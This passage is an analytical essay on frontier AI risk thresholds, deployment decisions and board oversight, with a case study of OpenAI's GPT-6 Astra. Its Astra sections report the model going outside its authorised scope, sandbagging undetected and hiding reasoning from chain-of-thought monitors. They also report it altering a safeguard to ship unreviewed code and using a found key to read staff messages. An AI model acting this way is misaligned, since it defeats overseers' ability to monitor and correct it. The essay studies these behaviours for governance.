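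| Amazon (February 2025) | "Material" help beyond public research and existing tools | Capability tests | Safeguards that stop malicious users from reliably drawing out the ability | No |

None of these numbers is a probability of harm. Google DeepMind's figure, a tenfold cut in the cost of an attack, comes closest to being useful for risk analysis, but it means little without information about attackers. If the cost falls from $10 million to $1 million, the developer needs to know how many groups can afford $1 million but not $10 million, which could be five or 500.

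The most precise thresholds concern AI research. Anthropic's is a doubling of the rate of progress. If effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year (three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently), doubling the rate means 81-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's Critical threshold is a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold is lower, since a tripling of the rate of progress would cross it but not OpenAI's. But crossing OpenAI's threshold stops development, while crossing Anthropic's leads to more security, monitoring and outside review.

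Precise numbers can still be hard to apply. Anthropic has to judge whether automation, rather than, say, more staff or computing power, plausibly explains much of the acceleration. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, citing a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach this threshold and had not always noticed past accelerations immediately. Anthropic also said it had not yet found any current model that crosses it. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing a Financial Times report, says Anthropic has activated part of its policy.

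Comparing OpenAI's two frameworks gives a rough check on whether its thresholds come from an accepted level of harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework sets the minimum at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its monetary threshold is more than 100 times lower, yet its upper two biological tiers match the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical tiers almost word for word, and its top cyber tier matches too.

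If OpenAI had calculated these thresholds from the size of the harm, a change that large should have moved them. One innocent explanation is that about the same level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice to a biological weapon, may raise the chance of both 60 deaths and 6,000 deaths. That seems plausible for biology but less so for cyberattacks, since causing $1 billion of damage probably takes much less skill than causing $200 billion.

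### A worked example with cyberattacks

This example, with invented figures, shows what is needed to turn an accepted level of risk into a capability threshold. A developer is concerned about cyberattacks that each cause over $1 billion of damage. Without its model, attackers make 20 serious attempts a year and 0.1% succeed, which gives 0.02 expected events a year, or one every 50 years. Society accepts an additional 0.01 expected events a year from the model.

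The total may then rise to 0.03 events a year, which is a success rate of 0.15% over 20 attempts. If the model had no safeguards and every attacker used it, it could raise the success rate from 0.1% to at most 0.15% without exceeding this limit.

Now the developer adds safeguards that return 90% of attempts to the old success rate, because those attackers get no useful help. The other 10% get the model's full help and succeed at some higher rate, *x*. The average has to stay at 0.15%:

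0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × *x* = 0.15%, so *x* = 0.6%

With these safeguards, the developer can accept a model that would give attackers a success rate of up to 0.6% if it were unguarded. Finally, the developer allows for its tests revealing only half of the model's ability. A model that appears to give attackers a 0.3% success rate might really give them 0.6%, so the threshold has to be 0.3%.

The result depends heavily on how well the safeguards work:

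| Attempts that the safeguards return to the old rate | Highest acceptable success rate with the model's full help | Threshold if tests show only half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15% | 0.075% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 99% | 5.1% | 2.55% |

A developer that believes its safeguards are 99% effective can therefore justify deploying a model that would, without them, give attackers a success rate 34 times the limit for an unsafeguarded model. If the safeguards are only 90% effective, a model at the 5.1% limit brings the average success rate to 0.6%, or 0.12 expected events a year. That is an increase of 0.1 events a year, ten times what society accepted. A small error in estimating a safeguard's failure rate can matter more than a large error in a capability test.

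Testers can't measure a 0.3% success rate directly, since that would take thousands of attempts at a billion-dollar attack, but they can test the stages of an attack. Suppose an attack has three stages, each with a 10% chance of success, which gives the original 0.1%. A model reaches the 0.3% threshold if it raises one stage from 10% to 30%, or all three to about 14.4%. A rule that flags any stage above 25% would catch the first increase but miss the second, although both triple the number of successful attacks, so the developer needs a rule that considers the stages together.

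The threshold also doesn't account for a rise in the number of attempts. If the model made attacks cheaper and attackers tried 40 times a year at the old success rate of 0.1%, the expected number of events per year would double to 0.04. That increase of 0.02 is twice the accepted amount, even though the model hasn't made any single attack more likely to succeed. The developer would need either a separate threshold for how much the model lowers the cost of an attack or a higher assumed number of attempts in the original calculation.

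### How large should the safety margin be?

The example uses a margin of a factor of two. Halving the whole limit is a crude way to apply it. In the first row of the table, this gives a threshold of 0.075%, which is below the 0.1% that attackers achieve without the model. It makes more sense to halve only the increase that the model causes. With safeguards at 90%, the true limit is 0.5 percentage points above the rate without the model, so the threshold would be 0.25 points above that rate, or 0.35%. A developer that says it applies "a margin of two" could therefore mean at least two different thresholds.

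A developer can estimate the factor from its own errors. If a model completed four stages of an attack in the first tests, and specialists later got it to complete eight, a factor of two has some basis. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy's version history that some of its evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. But Anthropic believed that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

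Margins for future growth are harder to set. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a sixfold buffer for increases in scale. The company later found that it had not designed its evaluations in one area to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The EU Code avoids setting a number and refers only to an "appropriate" margin.

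A developer can avoid choosing a factor by treating a threshold as crossed whenever it can't rule this out, as OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) illustrates with Astra. This works well when tests can show that a model clearly lacks an ability, but less well when the results are ambiguous, because somebody then has to judge how much doubt is enough to treat the threshold as crossed. The critical post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related point about the 2025 framework. OpenAI called its test results a lower bound on ability, but it needed an upper bound to set a safe limit and did not mention adding a buffer to get one.

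Adding margins can also make a threshold too strict. If a developer halves the permitted increase once for weak tests, again for safeguards that may decay and a third time for attackers' better tools, it falls from 0.5 points to about 0.06. Models that add very little risk would then need the full set of safeguards. That may be right for pandemic risk, but it would be excessive for most fraud. A developer can avoid some of this by estimating the errors together, since the tests, the safeguards and the attackers' tools probably won't all turn out at their worst at once.

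### Common faults

The easiest fault to find in a capability threshold is an undefined word. Amazon refers to "material" uplift, Anthropic to models that "significantly help" and OpenAI to "meaningful" assistance. Two people can accept the same test result and still disagree about whether the model has crossed such a threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that OpenAI's biological threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among 100,000 novices who wanted to build a weapon, 10 would succeed under the first reading and all 100,000 under the second.

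Companies have some excuse for not setting precise numbers, because a number chosen too early may turn out to be wrong, but they can correct it later. Anthropic similarly clarified an ambiguous phrase in version 3.0 of its policy, which described AI that compresses two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity, and within six weeks Anthropic said it meant progress.

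Some thresholds describe an impressive ability without a harm scenario. A sign of this is that nobody can say which safeguard would help, because nobody has said what it should prevent. The loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's 2026 governance framework tend to do this. The middle tier includes doing the work of a human expert on long, complex tasks and evading detection, but the table doesn't explain how these abilities would lead to 50 deaths. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Although an early threshold of this kind isn't evidence that risk below it is acceptable, it can still prompt developers to prepare. For example, OpenAI's High threshold for AI research mainly ensures that safety and security investments are under way before the Critical threshold is reached.

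Frameworks often don't specify how well safeguards must perform. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's standard for High models, under which safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and objects that this would describe adequate safeguards at any level of danger. A company with such a standard may be able to list its filters, monitors and access rules but unable to name a test result that would make it hold back the model. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them, and that for loss of control they typically describe open research directions. Anthropic's promise to keep its filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" is better, since testers can run the same attacks on the old and new filters. But that standard is based on what Anthropic had already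 built, which may be more or less robust than the risk requires.

Other thresholds do not account for changes in the outside threat. In the cyber example, suppose attackers start making 40 attempts a year for reasons unrelated to AI. The accepted increase of 0.01 events is now spread over twice as many attempts. With the same safeguards, the true limit therefore falls from 0.6% to 0.35% and the threshold from 0.3% to 0.175%, so a model that passed last year at 0.25% would now fail.

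This fault shows when a company rechecks a threshold only because it has a new model to release. A developer can guard against it by publishing its assumptions next to the threshold (here, 20 attempts a year, a 0.1% success rate and safeguards that work 90% of the time) and stating how much each can change before the developer must redo the calculation.

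## Deciding whether a model may be deployed

A published threshold has no effect until someone assesses a particular model against it. By then the developer has a finished or nearly finished product, and the test results often conflict. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues identify two questions at this stage, whether the risk is acceptable and what to do about deployment. The answer to the first does not always determine the answer to the second. A developer could find a model too dangerous for public release and still give it to 50 hospital security teams that need help finding flaws in their networks.

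### The steps of the decision

A complete decision takes six steps:

1. Collect the evidence. Testers should use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it good tools, since a determined attacker would look for both.
2. Place the model against each threshold, one type of risk at a time.
3. Test the safeguards by attacking them.
4. Estimate the residual risk, using the results of the first three steps.
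5. Choose whether to release the model, restrict the release, delay it or stop.
6. Record the reasons, including the evidence against the decision.

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI compiles a Capabilities Report on the model. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability tier. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reads the report and decides whether the model has reached the tier, or whether the group first needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts. The group also judges how good the tests were, so a high score alone doesn't determine its decision.

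A second document, the Safeguards Report, lists the ways the model could cause severe harm and matches each one to safeguards. It must also include evidence of how well the safeguards work and an assessment of the residual risk. OpenAI commits to choosing a measure and a pass mark for each safeguard, similar to the key control indicators that Campos and colleagues propose. But the overall standard is still that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

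The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. According to OpenAI, the group will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while dealing with severe risks. This is sensible when the problem is a bug in one filter, but it also gives the group a reason to prefer a restricted release to a delay, even when nobody yet knows whether the restrictions work.

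Delay is most valuable when a release can't be undone. In 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes the chief executive's reason: "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". A model's weights are the numbers that make it work, so whoever has them has the model. A restricted release suits a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can widen or narrow access later.

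### What a safety case adds

A safety case has to explain why a model's test scores show that it is safe, which a list of the scores doesn't do. For example, a developer might claim that criminals can't use its model to shut down a hospital. That claim could rest on three others: the model refuses such requests, monitors catch the requests it fails to refuse, and only vetted people can use it without those protections. Each of these needs its own evidence, so a critic can challenge the weakest one directly.

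OpenAI's framework lists claims of this kind. The three in the hospital example are its claims about malicious users, which it calls robustness, usage monitoring and trust-based access. For a model that might cause harm unprompted, the developer could argue that the model can't act alone, that it has good values, that it follows instructions, that people and other systems oversee it, or that it has no access to anything it could damage. Some of these arguments may no longer hold as models become more capable. For example, a developer can't claim that a model is unable to act alone once it can work unaided for a day.

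The main criticism of safety cases, which comes from industries that have used them for decades, is that the people who write them usually want the product approved and tend to find the evidence they are looking for. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and missed the key dangers.

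Safety cases can also make several weak protections look like one strong one. If three safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through when they fail independently, but one in ten gets through when the same attacks defeat all three. A developer can partly guard against both problems by paying another team to argue that the model is unsafe and giving decision-makers both arguments.

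### When the evidence is doubtful

When OpenAI has been unsure how to rate a model's risk, it has often chosen the higher rating. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could use a web browser and other tools by itself, as High for biological and chemical risk. It did so without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it rated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, High for cyber risk on the same reasoning. The rule makes sense because a rating that is too low may give an attacker real help, which is much worse than the needless refusals some biologists and programmers run into when the rating is too high.

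The rule also affects how testers score refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests for the High biological tier, including one on the practical knowledge that laboratory workers pick up from experience. Astra refused many of the questions on that test and scored 63%, below the indicative threshold of 80%. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they don't hide a model's knowledge, and this raised the score to 90%. Astra therefore crossed three of the four indicative thresholds instead of two, and OpenAI gave it a precautionary High rating.

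The number of thresholds crossed didn't decide the rating by itself. Later in September, OpenAI also rated two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High, although each crossed only two of the four thresholds in the published scores. That is a cautious choice, but it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that crossed only one.

Precautionary ratings lead to extra refusals and also carry less information. "Treated as High" can describe a model that raised only slight doubt or one far above the threshold. The rule also works best when the safeguards for the higher tier already exist, because a developer that can't rule out High can then switch on filters it has already built. Admitting doubt has much more serious consequences at Critical, where OpenAI's framework calls for a halt to development.

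OpenAI concluded that the doubt about Astra's biological rating was small enough that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. It used four tests for the Critical tier, and Astra stayed below the indicative threshold on all of them. Astra came closest on a test of predicting how well variants of a harmless virus assemble, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about the same.

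That conclusion is probably right, since most of the scores were well below the thresholds. But three of the four tests were new, and OpenAI writes that their thresholds were difficult to set. It based them partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. A test score is only a lower bound on ability, so a score below a provisional threshold doesn't rule the ability out. OpenAI also doesn't state how far below the threshold a model has to score.

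### GPT-6 Astra from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. Its framework requires the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework also requires extra safeguards during development for any model that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level. Its main text doesn't explain which requirement applies to a model that might already have reached it.

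OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let other work continue. The new controls included isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of Astra whenever it acted as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls the pause possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

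Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on the meaning of "specified". If OpenAI treated a doubtful Critical rating as it had treated doubtful High ratings, it had to stop all development until a Critical standard existed. OpenAI could reply that its new controls were that standard, so work that met them could continue. That is reasonable, but it means the company wrote the standard and began applying it within hours of needing it. The framework was meant to prevent this. In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level, but it had not done so.

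By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many smaller jobs involving Astra. OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also disclosed that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools.

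The threshold was only one reason for these measures. OpenAI says the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face breach, which involved a different model. That accident and the test result led to overlapping measures, and nobody outside the company can tell how much it would have paused for the test result alone.

On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The strongest evidence came from tests in which experts gave the model a goal and then supervised it without offering ideas. According to the system card, Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser that lacked some of its normal protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

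Other evidence was weaker. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but it may have seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. The security firm Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The framework refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI's experts describe two. OpenAI could have used these gaps to argue for a lower rating but did not do so.

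In the same announcement, OpenAI stated that Astra's safeguards minimised the risk of severe harm sufficiently for the model to be released. OpenAI had put new security requirements in place and then restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it formally declared the model Critical. The framework allows development to resume once adequate safeguards exist. Outsiders cannot check from the announcement whether Astra's safeguards were adequate, because it describes the controls and some test results but not the results the safeguards had to achieve.

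OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, calling it the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The company limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In the system card, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack under the default safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. Astra therefore has at least two levels of residual risk, and the higher one depends on how well OpenAI vets people and protects their accounts. OpenAI's public summary of its Safeguards Report does not quantify either level.

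The table lists the main claims the release relied on, with the evidence from the system card and the 1 September announcement.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can't get dangerous cyber help | Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training), against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside firms found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity | OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them |
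| Only trusted people get the strongest functions | Identity checks, added account security and phased access | Criminals may take over a trusted account |
| Astra stays within its authorised scope | It never attacked the planted targets in OpenAI's test, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of runs | In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, it attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs |
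| Monitors catch it if it doesn't | A monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught every attack on a planted target | When told to underperform secretly, Astra usually escaped detection. Harm can also occur before a monitor steps in |

The results on scope are the hardest to reconcile. Both tests used difficult hacking tasks to check whether Astra would attack something it shouldn't, but their results suggest opposite answers. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the attacks, which fell to 2 in 500 runs when the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly. However, customers often give vague instructions.

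Astra also often considered that the institute's environment might be fake. The 60 runs are less alarming if it attacks only when it correctly believes that its environment is simulated, but the institute points out that models from other developers had wrongly called real systems simulated before attacking them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one, so it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

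One result counted clearly against releasing Astra. The model was better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble. OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". It released Astra anyway because the model's results had improved overall on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. Better alignment can make up for weaker monitoring, since a model that misbehaves less needs less catching. But a model that can hide its reasoning is also harder to test for alignment, so weaker monitoring also weakens the evidence that alignment has improved.

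On 29 September OpenAI updated the system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI's framework requires a reassessment when a change in how people use a model means the existing reports no longer apply. Running an agent continuously seems likely to be such a change, because the agent has more time to make a mistake and a person has fewer chances to notice it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5

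In September 2026, however, OpenAI shelved the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after alignment tests in which, the Wall Street Journal reported, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

A capability threshold alone could not have produced that decision. A new version that is no better at hacking than the old one can still be more dangerous if it hacks without being asked. OpenAI's framework allows for this through its separate safeguards against misaligned models, but the main text doesn't set a rate of unauthorised actions at which OpenAI must hold a model back. GPT-6 Astra had gone outside its scope in 12% of the UK institute's original simulations, and OpenAI released it. The two decisions may be consistent, since OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6 Astra came out well, but nobody outside the company can confirm this without a stated limit.

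Anthropic used capability tiers in its decision about Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in the same month. According to its system card, the model had reached the chemical and biological threshold for help with known weapons, but not the next one, for help with new weapons. Reaching the first threshold meant that Anthropic's policy required at least its existing ASL-3 protections. Because the model had not reached the second, Anthropic did not have to extend those protections to a wider range of uses. The policy sets no fixed tests for either threshold, so the finding that the model had not reached the second is Anthropic's own judgement. The company benefits from that judgement, though it may still be correct.

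The two companies had already taken different positions in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic might have had better safeguards, less dangerous models or a higher tolerance for risk. Readers can't tell which from the public statements because the companies' thresholds have no common unit.

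### Adding the risks together

Most of these decisions treat one type of risk at a time. The earlier illustration gave each developer a yearly limit of 5 in 1,000,000 for each of four types, or 20 in 1,000,000 altogether. Suppose a developer's only model carries these residual risks:

| Type of risk | Estimated yearly risk per 1,000,000 | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | 4 | 5 | Pass |
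| Harmful manipulation | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| Loss of control | 4 | 5 | Pass |
| Cyber offence | 7 | 5 | Fail |
| All four together | 19 | 20 | Pass |

If the combined limit applies, the developer may release the model. If the separate limits apply, it must reduce the cyber risk by 2 or hold the model back. The head of sales will argue for using the combined limit, and the head of security for using the separate ones.

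A reasonable argument for the combined limit is that if the figures all refer to the same harm, such as an event that kills 1,000 people, society is no worse off when more of the risk comes from hacking and less from biology. A developer could also spend its safety budget wherever it removes the most risk. But this requires the four estimates to be about equally reliable. Otherwise the developer might use an optimistic guess of 4 for loss of control to offset a well-supported 7 for cyber risk, which separate limits would prevent.

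The simple total also assumes that the risks don't affect each other. OpenAI recognises in its framework that a model that can work alone for long periods and break through technical safeguards could undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk. In the example, suppose the loss-of-control figure of 4 holds only while the monitors work. If there is a 10% chance that the model can disable them, and the risk without them is 20, the true figure is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20, or 5.6. The model then fails a second separate limit, and the total rises to 20.6, so the model fails the combined limit as well.

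Company frameworks generally don't say which test governs because their risk ratings, such as High in biology or Critical in cyber security, are not quantities that can be added. The main text of OpenAI's framework sets thresholds and safeguards for each category but no limit on the total. For Astra, OpenAI reported Critical for cyber security, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI research. A reader can't tell whether a High rating for AI research would have changed the decision.

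A developer with numerical estimates could require a model to stay within both a separate limit for each type of risk and a combined limit on the total. The separate limits would catch a single large risk, and the combined limit would catch many moderate risks if society set it below the sum of the separate limits. For instance, if the combined limit were 15, a model at 4 on all four types would pass each separate test but fail the combined one because its total is 16. A developer that has only tiers could at least write down in advance what it will do when a model reaches the upper tier in two areas at once, or when two tests of the same property disagree. If two tests disagree, the developer could act on the more worrying result until somebody explains the difference.

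### Use inside the company

Staff often use a model before any customer does, so the first decision is frequently whether to deploy it internally. Internal use can also harm other companies, as when Hugging Face was breached while OpenAI was evaluating its models. Those models had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products did at the time, and OpenAI believes, after testing this in retrospect, that the public safeguards would have prevented the incident.

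A developer's staff can give a model access that few customers would, such as to the code for its monitors and for the next model. Testers also need versions with the filters off. But the company knows who its users are, can stop a job quickly, and may find problems before the public encounters them. OpenAI says its experience with Astra inside the company shaped the monitoring it later applied to customers.

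OpenAI's framework covers some of this period, since it applies to agents that only staff use if the agents represent a substantial increase in capability. A High cyber rating requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". The main text doesn't define that phrase, so a company could run a long trial with a few hundred engineers and argue that the requirement didn't yet apply. A Critical rating requires safeguards throughout development, so such a trial would need them.

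For Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. To estimate how Astra would behave, OpenAI replayed the final turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its staff, with simulated tools. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Astra changed a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code, and in another it found a secret key and used it to read staff messages.

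A rate of 34 in 54,218 is about 0.06%, or roughly 630 serious flags if engineers gave Astra a million tasks. If they gave it twice as many tasks as they gave its predecessor, the number of incidents would hardly fall. A decision about internal use therefore needs both a lower rate per task and a limit on either total incidents or how widely staff may use the model.

The system card has pages of results on how Astra treats customers' requests, but only three paragraphs on internal deployment. Those paragraphs omit the date staff first used the model, the number of staff who had access, and the score the model needed in the evaluation. Some of these details might help an attacker, but the date and the required score probably wouldn't, and with them an outsider could check whether the safeguards came before or after the model's first use.

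## Organising review by the board

The executives who decide whether to release a model are usually also responsible for the company's revenue. An oversight body is a board, board committee or trust that supervises management but does not run the company, so it can check the decision with less at stake in the launch. This check is only useful if its members see the evidence in time and can act when they disagree.

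### What the standards ask of directors

Under clause 5.2 of ISO 31000, top management is accountable for managing risk, and oversight bodies are accountable for overseeing how management does it. At the sports club, the organiser of the fireworks display has to keep the crowd 100 metres back, and the club's committee has to make sure that the organiser has a way of doing this that works. The committee members don't have to measure the distance themselves, but if the organiser never measured it and they never asked, they have failed too.

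Organisations often expect an oversight body to understand the risks and to ensure both that they are considered when the organisation sets its objectives and that the systems for managing them are "operating effectively". Knowing that the company has monitors isn't enough to meet that standard. Directors would also need to know how many staged attacks the monitors caught last month and which parts of the company they don't cover.

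The clause also links the leadership of both groups to deciding how much and what type of risk the organisation may take. This is a good reason for directors to help set the criterion rather than receive it from management. But they should judge whether risks are appropriate "in the context of the organization's objectives", and directors whose objective is to lead the market could judge a great deal of risk to be appropriate.

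COSO's 2017 guidance lists board oversight first among its 20 principles and calls for directors with enough skill and independence to challenge management. NIST's AI framework instead makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI, so a company could follow that advice without its board ever discussing a release.

The Three Lines Model (2020), from the Institute of Internal Auditors, separates three jobs that companies tend to blur:

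- The first line runs the risk. At the club, these are the volunteers who set up and light the fireworks. At an AI developer, they are the research and product teams.
- The second line advises and challenges them. The club's safety officer can tell the volunteers to move a mortar. A developer's internal safety group does similar work.
- The third line is internal audit, which had no part in the work. A member who wasn't at the display checks whether the safety officer really measured the distances, and reports to the committee.

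Internal auditors report to the board so that management can't soften their findings. A safety group rarely has that protection. Even if its members are expert and brave, they work for the executives whose plans they criticise, so the group's approval doesn't give the board an independent check on management.

The EU Code of Practice uses much the same division. Its Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who own it, and providing assurance that the process works. A company is presumed to comply if, among other things, it gives oversight to a board committee or another independent body, and gives monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. Signatories must also provide the staff, money, information and computing power that these jobs need. The commitment doesn't require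 the oversight body to have a veto over releases.

### The duty of directors under Delaware law

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks central to the business. The best-known recent case, *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received warnings about contamination, but the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss food safety, and its minutes showed no sign that the warnings had reached the directors. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors to proceed.

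The duty is modest. Directors who set up a sensible reporting system, pay attention to it and still make a bad decision generally avoid liability, because a claimant has to show bad faith. The lawsuits also seek compensation for the company, so they protect people outside it only indirectly.

Courts have mostly applied directors' duty of oversight to breaches of law, and less to business risks that turned out badly. The duty may therefore be more relevant to AI than it was a few years ago. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 if it fails to follow its own governance framework. A board that never asks whether the company follows its framework is therefore neglecting a legal obligation as well as a safety policy.

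### OpenAI's safety committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025), the internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a designate makes the decisions, including whether to accept any residual risk. The group belongs to the second line. Leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who settles any disagreement within it. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says can't "filibuster". The appendix on decision-making gives internal audit no role.

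The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process and can demand reports and review decisions. Where necessary, the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. Either step could still work after launch, unless people have already downloaded the model.

The committee's position strengthened in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in return for allowing this. Under one of them, directors making safety and security decisions may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. That removes much of the problem with ISO's reference to objectives, at least formally.

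The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board. Fortune (2025) describes it as a four-person panel with authority to halt releases it finds unsafe. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, doesn't sit on the company's board but has "full observation rights" at its meetings and access to the information it receives about AI safety decisions.

There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Kolter testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony shows that the committee can slow a release, but the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A fortnight's delay to a minor product would be little evidence that the committee could stop the release of a flagship model.

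It is also unclear which actions need the committee's approval. Not For Private Gain reports that the committee has a right to approve actions "relating to safety and security", but OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines those words. They might cover only releases, or also how OpenAI tests a model before release. The breach of Hugging Face happened during such tests.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and before it reaches customers. The decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee. The added reviews are an improvement, but "may" leaves open who decides which cases go to the committee.

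The committee has less say over the criteria. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership then decides. Material changes to the governance framework of May 2026 go to the committee "for oversight", and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. Neither document requires the committee or the subsidiary's board to approve a change before it takes effect.

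Directors are therefore certain to see changes only to the governance framework, which Not For Private Gain considers the weaker of the two documents. It doesn't include, for instance, the commitment to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI could close this gap by having the committee vote on the new thresholds in the rewrite described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

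### Anthropic and its trust

Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out its policy, since the first version in 2023. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), staff wrote reports on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision. They had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The board approved changes to the policy itself after consulting the Trust.

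Anthropic's board approved the criteria but was only told about a release, whereas OpenAI's committee can stop a release but doesn't approve the criteria. Both arrangements have a weakness, because management can interpret the criteria loosely when a board controls only the criteria, and can rewrite them when a committee controls only releases.

Anthropic describes the governance commitments in version 3.4 (July 2026) as similar to those in the previous policy. The February 2026 rewrite seems to have added some checks. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it gave the CSO (probably the chief science officer), the chief executive, the board and the Trust "veto points" on big advances in capability. He also warns that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, and that the whole arrangement therefore rests on trust in the company. The strength of the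 vetoes also depends on who decides which advances count as big.

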